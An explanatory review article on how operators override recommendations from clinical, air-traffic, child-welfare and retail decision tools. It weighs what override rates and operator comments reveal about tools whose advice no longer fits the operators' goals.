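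Even for the same tool, measured performance depends heavily on whether researchers evaluate each hospitalisation or each prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest relevant score from each hospitalisation, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly measure is closer to what a nurse experiences. Two other teams who assessed individual predictions found higher AUROCs, between 0.75 and 0.86, over horizons of 4 to 12 hours. They studied locally tuned versions and analysed the scores differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the tuning.

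One of those teams, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), looked for deterioration over time and found none. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, they ran the tool silently, so that its scores could not influence treatment, for about five and a half months at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Their finding is compatible with Kopanitsa's results, because they tracked discrimination from week to week, not calibration, and AUROC had also barely changed after six months in three of Kopanitsa's four systems.

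Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions for the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in clinical research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that wants to improve its quality reports and a doctor who wants to treat infections sooner could therefore reach different but correct conclusions about how good the tool is.

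Doctors presumably also want to hear about patients they have not already noticed. They order a blood test for lactate when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues did a similar check using the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and found a much smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90. How much the tool adds to clinicians' own suspicions remains uncertain.

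### Retinal screening in Thailand

In the sepsis studies, researchers have to infer from clinicians' orders what they wanted, but researchers studying an eye-screening tool in Thailand asked the clinicians there directly. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches it early, and Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google had developed a deep-learning system that detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

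For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain standard. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they believed the image showed no disease, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

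Part of this is distribution shift, because the images from the clinics were darker and blurrier than the ones Google had used for training. Better lighting or a model that works on poor images would help. But the rule also included a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a needless trip. The risk that justifies a referral depends on that judgement, as a similar one determines when to operate on a suspected ovarian tumour. Referral makes sense above a risk of about 2% if a missed case is 50 times as bad as a needless trip, and above about 0.5% if it is 200 times as bad. Two people who agree that a patient's risk is 1% can therefore disagree about the referral.

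The original rule required a referral for every patient whose image the system rejected, regardless of what the nurse could see in the image or how hard the trip would be. A nurse who knows that a patient has no car and will lose a day's pay may consider a needless trip much worse than the designers did. The nurses may also have mistaken some diseased eyes for healthy ones. If so, the disagreement was about the risk of disease, and a specialist's opinion could settle it.

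Consistent with this reading, the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that this spared patients unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. Without requiring the model to accept more images, the new protocol changed what happened after a rejection, which was the part of the rule that had conflicted with the nurses' aims.

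A later trial suggests that accuracy was not the main obstacle. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) tested a deep-learning system on 7,651 patients in Thailand. It detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists who read the images, with a similar false-alarm rate. Clinics still referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. Matching specialists on gradable images does not settle how clinics should handle patients whose images cannot be graded.

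### What the operators wanted

The Thai study identified a conflict of goals because its researchers spent eight months visiting clinics and talking to nurses, but it did not measure how often the nurses disagreed with the system for that reason. The larger studies count errors over hundreds of thousands of predictions, but they cannot identify such conflicts because they compare each prediction with an outcome, not with what the clinician would have chosen.

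At Michigan, 13% of the patients the new sepsis model flagged had sepsis, or about one real case for every seven false alarms. A doctor who would accept ten needless checks to catch one case early would want those alerts, but a doctor who would accept only five would not. The alerts are therefore misaligned with what the second doctor wants, even though the model's error rate is the same for both. We cannot tell from Wong and colleagues' figures how many doctors held each view.

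Kopanitsa did not ask clinicians how much deterioration they would accept before they stopped trusting a tool, and lists this among the study's limits. The study had records of how often clinicians acknowledged or overrode alerts from Systems A and B, but these rates had no clear association with the loss of calibration. Clinicians may not have noticed that the predicted risks were inaccurate, or they may have been overriding alerts for other reasons, such as having already examined the patient.

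Air traffic control has no comparable record yet because such tools are still at the research stage there. Researchers can at least use simulators to give controllers advice that is correct by the tool's own measure and record whether they take it.

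## Why do operators reject recommendations that are correct by the tool's own measure?

Carvell and colleagues note that researchers have tried to automate air traffic control for more than fifty years. Controllers have rejected several of the resulting aids. Some were unreliable or raised too many false alarms, but that does not explain every case. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a European prototype called CORA, which offered controllers a ranked list of solutions drawn from their colleagues' methods. In small trials, controllers liked it overall, but they sometimes doubted that a solution would work and spent a lot of time searching the list for one they preferred. Controllers in Lisbon preferred to turn aircraft and those in Malmö preferred to change their altitude, so a ranking that suited one centre would not have suited the other.

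Trials like these cannot show whether controllers rejected bad advice or good advice they did not want. Three later experiments came closer by giving controllers advice that would resolve the conflict.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The MUFASA project tested whether air traffic controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. Nobody could build such a machine, so the researchers simulated one. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, most of them working en-route positions, first resolved a series of conflicts by hand. About three weeks later, they received advice from what they believed was an automated aid. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and the other half was a colleague's different but safe solution.

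Each scenario lasted two minutes and contained one planned conflict among other traffic. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, so controllers could change only headings and speeds. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice. The researchers disguised the repeated scenarios by rotating the map and renaming the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

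Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, reported that controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster. Westin gives the figures:

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Average time to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
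| Average time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance and average response time are statistically significant. But the controllers also rejected 64 of 256 (25%) of their own solutions. (TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, lists 61.) They rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, so more than half of those rejections might have happened even if the advice had copied the controller's own earlier choice.

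The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as the origin of the advice did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, they accepted some advice they would have rejected with more time, and the acceptance rate overstates how well the advice matched what they wanted.

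Controllers rejected their own solutions faster than a colleague's. Westin had expected the opposite, because a colleague's solution would look obviously unfamiliar. This may be because some of the replays poorly matched what the controller preferred. A controller might have learned a better method since the first session, or remembered the first attempt as a bad one.

### Inconsistency, bias and the display

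Westin, Borst and Hilburn's 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested three explanations for the rejected replays. Controllers might distrust machines, the display might not have made the advice clear, or controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees.

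To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, leaving too few rejections to compare the two sources. Two said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the group rated the supposedly human advice as safer and closer to their own methods, even though the solutions were the same under both labels. This hints at a bias against machine advice, though it did not change what the controllers did.

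The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed which headings were blocked at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed this for every speed the aircraft could fly. They found the fuller version easier to understand but accepted the same share of advice with both. They accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that matched a colleague's. The difference is in the same direction as in MUFASA, but it is only two pieces of advice and is not statistically significant.

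To measure consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers resolve the same disguised conflict four times, with two aircraft approaching at right angles. They compared the solutions in four ways, including which aircraft the controller turned and which ended up in front. By at least one of these comparisons, ten controllers did the same thing all four times, and all 14 did so at least three times.

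This is a lenient standard. When there are only two possibilities, someone tossing a coin has a 62.5% chance of getting the same result at least three times out of four. One comparison was based on whether the aircraft that the controller turned first passed in front of the other or behind it. Eleven of the 14 controllers were consistent by this comparison, while coin tosses would produce about nine. However, all five experienced controllers were consistent, and controllers who rated themselves as consistent tended to be so.

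Westin also analysed the solutions that the 16 Shannon controllers had produced by hand, when each controller solved four conflicts four times. For the four conflicts, 15, 7, 13 and 16 controllers put the same aircraft in front at least three times, compared with about ten expected from coin tossing. In the conflicts with 15 and 16 consistent controllers, they all chose the same aircraft as one another, so the order may have depended more on the geometry than on personal style. The details varied much more, with 20 different combinations of aircraft, manoeuvre and direction in the 64 attempts at the conflict where 15 controllers were consistent about the order.

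This could explain many of the rejected replays. A controller may always want aircraft A to go first, but sometimes turn A to the right and sometimes turn B behind it. Advice copied from one occasion has the right order but may have the wrong details for the next. The 2015 results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Westin and colleagues add that some of MUFASA's "own" solutions were averages over several attempts, and that the researchers may have chosen these solutions using the wrong definition of a controller's style.

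### Personal, group and optimised advice

The MAHALO project of 2022 replaced the replays with advice from computer models. Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers and analysed data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first resolved six conflicts six times by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent and responded to its advice on two of those conflicts, nine times each.

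The study tested three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed patterns in the controller's own solutions, and group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers. Optimised advice, like the 15-degree turn in the earlier example, came from an algorithm that ignored the controllers' solutions. The researchers presented each kind at three levels of explanation: a line showing the new heading, the line with a diagram of blocked headings, or the line and diagram with text stating how far apart the aircraft would pass.

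If matching the person were what mattered, personal advice should have done best throughout. The controllers' ratings of how much they agreed with the advice show no such pattern:

| Conflict | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, second | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first | Personal, optimised | Group |
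| Sweden, second | Personal, group | Optimised |

The size of controllers' changes to the advice also reversed. In the first Italian conflict, they altered the planned separation by an average of 0.5 miles for optimised advice and 1.6 miles for personal advice. In the first Swedish conflict, they altered it by 2.0 miles for optimised advice and 0.7 miles for personal advice.

One reason is that the personal advice did not reliably reflect how each controller solved conflicts. Each controller had solved each conflict only six times, which was too little data to train a model, so the researchers based the personal advice on whatever patterns they could find. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, the direction and the resulting separation. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was.

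The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it appeared early and left a margin of about 7 miles, while in Sweden it appeared more than a minute later and left about 10.5 miles. Because the two groups were in effect responding to different tools, the reversal does not show that Italian and Swedish controllers want different things.

The difference between a controller's usual separation and the one in the optimised advice explained much of the response. The researchers split the controllers in each country into two halves by the size of this difference. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer half left the separation alone, while the typical change in the other half was 2.6 miles. In the second Swedish conflict, the typical changes were 1.1 and 3.2 miles, and both halves mostly reduced the separation because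 they wanted less than the tool provided.

The evidence for this is good but uneven. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four conflicts gave up to 84 comparisons between the halves, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and in ten of those the half whose usual margin was closer to the tool's responded better.

Explanations did not raise acceptance overall, and if anything acceptance was slightly lower with them. Westin and colleagues point out that the text included the separation the advice would produce, so controllers could more easily see that it was not the one they wanted. A controller who wants 9 miles and learns that a turn will leave 6.5 has a good reason to change the turn. Clearer explanations can therefore increase overrides when the tool and the operator have different goals. The researchers conclude that an explanation should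 help operators judge whether the advice suits the situation, whether or not they then accept it.

### What the tools leave out

A controller's preferred margin depends on what it costs, which changes with the traffic. Zou and colleagues measured this with a path-planning program that can put more or less weight on separation relative to delay. They raised the weight on separation from 0 to 0.8 in simulations with 2 and with 20 aircraft:

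| Aircraft | Average separation gained | Average delay added | Delay per extra mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 miles | 17.6 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 20 | 1.9 miles | 61.5 seconds | 32 seconds |

A controller who would accept ten seconds of delay for an extra mile would welcome this setting in quiet traffic and object to it in busy traffic. The controller's priorities are the same in both cases, but the setting matches them only in quiet traffic. These simulations show how the delay needed for extra separation changes with traffic, but not how much delay controllers would accept, because no controllers took part.

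A route's style is harder to quantify than the separation between aircraft. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, optimised routes often satisfy every programmed limit but still look erratic or robotic to controllers. Some of the objections are practical. Odd routes are hard to describe in standard radio phrases, and programs that learn by trial and error tend to issue many tiny corrections, which adds to pilots' workload. A developer could penalise extra instructions, but that would cover only the part of style that someone had specified.

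The same paper proposes Agent Mallard, a program that chooses from a library of strategies that expert controllers use and checks each choice in a simulator. So far, UK controllers have reviewed it only in preliminary walkthroughs. The library would probably remove the strangest manoeuvres, but MUFASA suggests that disagreement would remain. All the advice in that experiment came from human controllers, yet controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions.

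Other needs arise only after the tool is in use. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise its security patrols so that attackers could not predict them. *Generative AI for Social Impact* (Kong, Kim et al., 2025), which comes from the group that developed ARMOR, describes the program as a success. It reports that the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals adopted the approach, and that it saved more than $100 million. But the agencies regularly had new requirements that were hard to quantify, such as moving staff for the Olympics. Translating these into the program's terms was error-prone and often took sustained manual work.

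A schedule can therefore be the best one for an ordinary week but wrong for the week of the Olympics, even though the program has calculated everything correctly. Kong and colleagues do not report how often staff changed the schedules, so the case shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is. They describe a similar problem in Ethiopia, where an algorithm can choose which rural health posts to upgrade to reach the most people, but its calculation leaves out other priorities that health experts have.

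### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

So far, a good match has meant that the tool recommends what the operator would have done. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people care more about an adviser's decision or the reasons for it. They recruited 121 people in the US and the UK, measured their values with a 21-item questionnaire, and gave them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three chatbots.

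One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. If a participant's answers ranked caring for others above achievement, the researchers took the party to be the decision that the participant's values favoured. The replies were then as follows, with the share of choices each chatbot received across all the dilemmas when participants said which one they would want to ask:

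| Chatbot matches | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser shared the participants' values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour, and its lead over each of the other advisers was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, as long as it starts from something they care about.

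When participants chose an adviser for new tasks without seeing its replies first, this lead disappeared and none of the three chatbots was reliably ahead. The balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the chatbot that shared only their reasons to the one that shared both. The share of people who refused all three also rose as the chatbot's role grew, from 12% when it would only be consulted to 27% when it would draft a message for review and 38% when it would act for them. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so differences between tasks cannot explain the rise from 12% to 38%.

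These choices were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire without asking participants what they would do. Some participants may have liked the "reasons only" chatbot because they agreed with its decision. Participants also chose whom to ask, which is different from following advice. A controller with 15 seconds to respond probably has less use for a second opinion than someone thinking about a party. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that the best adviser is always the one that predicts the operator's choice.

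### Are the rejections simply mistakes?

Controllers who reject their own earlier solutions were not necessarily wrong on either occasion, because a conflict can have more than one acceptable solution. Westin cites research showing that controllers usually settle for one that is good enough. If two turns are both good enough, a controller with no strong preference may choose one this month and the other next month without making a mistake, and the tool that recommended the first turn was not misaligned either.

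The instructions in MUFASA also made rejection reasonable. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. This may have led to more rejections than would occur in a working control centre. The instructions should not affect the comparison between a controller's own solutions and a colleague's, because they applied equally to both.

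In MAHALO, the size of the changes suggests that error was not the main explanation. In the second Swedish conflict, the half of the controllers who were further from the tool's margin typically cut it by 3.2 miles, from about 10.5 to about 7.3, which is still well above the legal minimum of 5. Calling this a mistake assumes that a wider margin is always better, which is exactly where the controllers' judgment differed from the tool's measure.

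In MUFASA, controllers rejected less advice in heavy traffic than in light traffic, whereas careless rejections should become more common under pressure. They also took longer to reject advice (6.9 seconds on average) than to accept it (4.7 seconds). The extra time suggests some thought, although they may also have spent it finding another solution.

Even so, some of the rejections were probably mistakes. The controllers had only seconds to decide, and the published results cover how often and how fast they rejected advice, not whether what they did instead was better. An override alone is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the tool.

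Acceptance is also weak evidence of quality. Westin warns that a tool that imitates its operator can gain trust regardless of how well it performs. To learn why controllers rejected advice, researchers could show it to them again after the session, with no time limit. A controller who now accepts the advice probably made a mistake the first time, while one who still rejects it and can say what is missing has identified something the tool's objective leaves out.

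## Can operators tell when a tool no longer fits the situation?

How much an override reveals about a recommendation depends on how often operators override good recommendations as well as misaligned ones. Suppose that 5% of a tool's recommendations are misaligned, and that operators override 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 recommendations, operators would override 30 of the 50 misaligned ones and 95 of the other 950. The override rate would be 12.5%, and only 30 of the 125 overrides (24%) would involve a misaligned recommendation.

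A recommendation has a 5% chance of being misaligned before the operator responds. By Bayes' rule, an override raises that chance to 24% and an acceptance lowers it to 2.3%. An override is therefore evidence of misalignment, though it is still probably a false alarm.

Now suppose that conditions change and 15% of the recommendations are misaligned. If operators behave as before, they override 90 of the 150 misaligned recommendations and 85 of the other 850. Misalignment has tripled, but the override rate has risen only from 12.5% to 17.5%. In general, if m is the share of recommendations that are misaligned, h the share of those that operators override, and f the share of the rest that they override, then

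override rate = f + m(h − f)

With these figures, each extra percentage point of misalignment adds half a point to the override rate. A manager would need about 800 decisions from before the change and 800 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. A hospital-wide alert might produce that many in days, but a tool that a few surgeons use for a rare operation might take years.

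Even with enough data, no one can tell from the rate alone which of the three quantities has changed. The rate would also rise to 17.5% if misalignment stayed at 5% and operators began overriding about 15% of good recommendations instead of 10%. If misalignment tripled but tired operators caught only 27% of the bad recommendations, the rate would stay at 12.5%. The finding that controllers rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions suggests that f can be well above 10%.

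To measure h and f, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong. They rarely know this outside a laboratory, but a software fault in Pennsylvania made it possible to find out.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses hundreds of administrative records to produce a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported to the hotline again. When the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen also labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

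Some of the database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed score and the correct one.

The workers investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those where the label was an error. They were better at noticing when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations tended to support the workers' decisions. In that range, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases that workers had sent for investigation, compared with 15% of the others.

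This is good evidence that operators can resist a tool's errors, but the workers' overrides of mandatory labels were a weak signal of those errors. The workers overrode 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, they overrode about 31% of the correct ones, so an override was only about 1.4 times as likely when the label was wrong, compared with six times in the worked example. The workers also showed little sign of correcting overestimates outside the highest range of scores.

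De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to the other information they had. The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had also done the job for years without a score, and it is unclear whether workers who started after the tool arrived would do as well.

A worker who investigated a low-scoring case may have done so because the caller described something alarming, not because the worker thought the score was wrong. The child benefits either way, but workers can compensate for a faulty tool without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found this fault if the screen had displayed the inputs behind each score. They also see a risk that workers would have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the original records.

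### What operators write when they override

Operators' comments can show why they overrode a tool, which a count of overrides cannot. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, staff could type a reason when they overrode an alert. The hospitals kept these comments for audit, but nobody used them to look for faults until a student researcher noticed how angry some were. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then examined the comments systematically in *Cranky comments* (2019).

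One alert warned that patients on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3," a user wrote. The alert also appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospitals corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another alert prompted doctors to check the blood level of cyclosporine in patients who were using it only as eye drops.

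During the study, which lasted almost two years, 282 rules produced alerts, and 120 of them received at least ten comments. The researchers read a sample of comments on each of the 120 and checked them against the patients' records. They classified 62 rules as broken, meaning that at least one alert had contradicted the rule's own logic. Another 13 worked as written but ignored something important in the patient's chart. These 75 rules made up more than a quarter of the active rules, and the true share may be higher because nobody investigated the rules with fewer than ten comments.

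The researchers also tested whether they could find the faulty rules without reading everything. Ranking the rules by how often their alerts drew a comment gave an AUROC of 0.487, which is no better than guessing. Ranking them by the share of comments containing irritated words or punctuation gave 0.723. Of the top 20 rules in the second ranking, 16 were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random selection of 20.

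These alerts were hand-written rules, not AI models, which probably made their faults easier to see. A doctor can tell when an alert recommends a drug the patient is already taking. But if a model estimates a patient's risk at 30% when it should be 15%, nothing in the chart contradicts it, so the doctor has no clear error to report.

The method also depends on people writing something useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed their own text for less than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

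Even when operators give a sincere reason for overriding an alert, they may not disagree with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of 1,243 times, or about 60%. In 88% of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The doctors were mostly postponing a decision, so a manager who took 60% as the rate of bad advice would be badly mistaken.

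### Overrides that lowered profits

An override can be informative and still make the result worse on average. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The retailer followed the tool in some randomly chosen stores and the merchants in others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing.

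One explanation is that the merchants had information about newer products that the tool lacked. Kesavan and Kushwaha give such private information as the usual reason firms allow overrides. A newer product also has a shorter sales history for a tool to learn from.

But the merchants may not have judged newer products any better than old ones. If a justified override gains $2 and a needless one loses $1, the operators in the worked example gain $60 and lose $95 per 1,000 recommendations when 5% are misaligned, so the retailer would do better to forbid overrides. When 15% are misaligned, the same operators gain $180 and lose $85, even though they are no better at telling which recommendations are misaligned.

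This is a reason to examine overrides separately for each kind of case. If new products make up 5% of decisions and their override rate doubles from 12.5% to 25%, the overall rate rises by only about 0.6 percentage points, which is easy to miss. The experiment judged the merchants by profit, the retailer's goal, so a merchant who kept a slow-selling part because a regular customer depended on it would have counted as mistaken.

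### Doctors and a failing heart-sound tool

The Allegheny workers had their own sources of information and usually saw scores that were close to correct. Operators may do worse when a tool that has been reliable deteriorates. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of looking for information and thinking the problem through. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the tool raised no alarm.

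In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had told them it was 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers to be right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

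The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the system's answer. Many researchers have proposed this method, called cognitive forcing, as a remedy for automation bias. Here it did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first. The group's first answers also show unaided accuracy, which did not fall significantly across the blocks. From the second block onwards, participants were less accurate with the tool than without it, and they often changed correct first answers to wrong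 ones.

Participants' ratings suggest why. On average, their confidence in their own answers had fallen by the third block, but their trust in the system had fallen only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

Counting overrides gives a different picture from asking people what they noticed. There were only two possible answers, and in the last block the system was always wrong, so a participant was right exactly when they overrode it. The 58% accuracy in that block is therefore also the override rate, close to the 60% in the worked example. In the first block the system was wrong once in ten recordings, and an accuracy of 81% implies an override rate between 9% and 29%, depending on how many participants caught that one error. The override rate at least doubled,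 although 42 of the 48 participants did not volunteer that anything had changed. A hospital that pooled its doctors' decisions could have seen the failure even if most individual doctors did not report it.

A fall from 90% to 0% is much larger than would be expected with most tools, and a smaller decline would be harder to see in the log. All participants also completed the blocks in the same order, and the last block combined wrong answers with mismatched sound and picture, so the study cannot separate their effects. Participants had no access to the patient or to other test results. They also worked without the interruptions and deadlines that would probably make the task harder on a real ward.

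### Failures confined to one condition

In the heart-sound experiment, the tool became worse for every patient. A tool can also keep working well in most situations and fail in one, like the self-driving car in snow described earlier. To catch this, an operator has to learn which situation causes the failures.

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) had online volunteers decide whether a probe should land on Mars. The decision depended on the positions of navigation satellites, dust storms near the landing site and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. The volunteers gave their opinion, then saw the opinion of an "AI Mission Computer" and made the final decision. For 90 of the volunteers, the computer's advice on whether to land was always right. For another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed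 under one specific condition, which nobody told them about.

Some volunteers received information about the satellites, storms and entry angle before they assessed the landing plan, while others saw only charts of the plan. The first group made better judgements before and after the computer's advice. They were also better at working out where the computer went wrong, and their trust in it matched its reliability more closely. This fits the Allegheny result, where the workers could consult sources other than the score.

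However, the volunteers had favourable conditions for learning. They had no time limit, and with an accuracy of 60% they met about four failures in ten landings. Suppose instead that the troublesome situation makes up 2% of the work and the tool fails in half of those cases. An operator who receives 20 recommendations a shift would then meet one failure every five shifts on average, along with 99 sound recommendations. Many operators would also learn of the failure only much later, if ever.

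A designer can supply the experience that operators lack. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, reports a study in which 272 people received information about an AI system's performance in five forms. Stating its overall accuracy, the most common approach, did not improve their decisions. Information about how it had done on similar past cases did, especially when the system was confident but wrong. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had only an overall accuracy figure.

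Such records help only if the developer has relevant past cases and the tool can identify which ones are similar to the current situation. They also would not reflect a change in the operator's goals, such as a new preference for wider margins, because they would still list the old advice as successful.

Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to over-reliance than members of the public of similar age and education, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think military education is a likely reason but say they cannot prove it. The experiment tested whether people reject a piece of bad advice, which is easier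 than noticing that a familiar tool has slowly become worse.

Good tools make that second task harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more over-reliance errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Operators of a tool that has passed demanding tests therefore get little practice in catching mistakes.

### Fatigue and too many alerts

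Tired or overloaded operators stop examining each recommendation and respond in whatever way takes the least effort, which for a hospital alert usually means dismissing it. This is called alert fatigue, and a tool with as many false alarms as the sepsis models gives staff ample reason for it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that reminded emergency staff to verify patients' home medicines. How often staff overrode it depended on how many patients there were and how ill they were. People also seem to have entered the meaningless text in the Saudi records just to get past a screen, although nobody asked them why they entered it.

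When an operator must either accept advice or replace it, accepting it is usually easier, as the MUFASA controllers may have done in heavy traffic. Overload can therefore raise the override rate for one tool and lower it for another, even if neither tool has changed.

In both cases it also makes the rate less informative. Suppose the operators in the worked example examine only half of the recommendations and handle the rest by habit, either accepting all of them or dismissing all of them:

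| How operators respond | Override rate, 5% misaligned | Override rate, 15% misaligned | Decisions needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine every recommendation | 12.5% | 17.5% | 800 |
| Examine half, accept the rest | 6.3% | 8.8% | 1,700 |
| Examine half, dismiss the rest | 56.3% | 58.8% | 6,100 |

The last column gives the approximate number of decisions needed before and after the change for an 80% chance of detecting it. A hospital with badly overloaded staff would need nearly eight times as much data as one whose staff read every alert. These figures hold only if staff attention stays constant, but a bad winter on the wards could easily move the override rate by more than 2.5 points on its own.

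The direct evidence on alert fatigue mostly comes from rule-based alerts, and much of it is descriptive. Researchers can see that staff dismiss many alerts, but they can't attribute this to fatigue without knowing which alerts deserved attention. For example, if 95% of a tool's alerts are wrong, a doctor who dismisses 95% of them may still be reading every one.

### Making the override rate usable

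The missing quantities can be measured. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that organisations plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many their reviewers catch. This gives an estimate of h. If experts also review a sample of ordinary cases to estimate f, the formula can be turned round:

m = (override rate − f) / (h − f)

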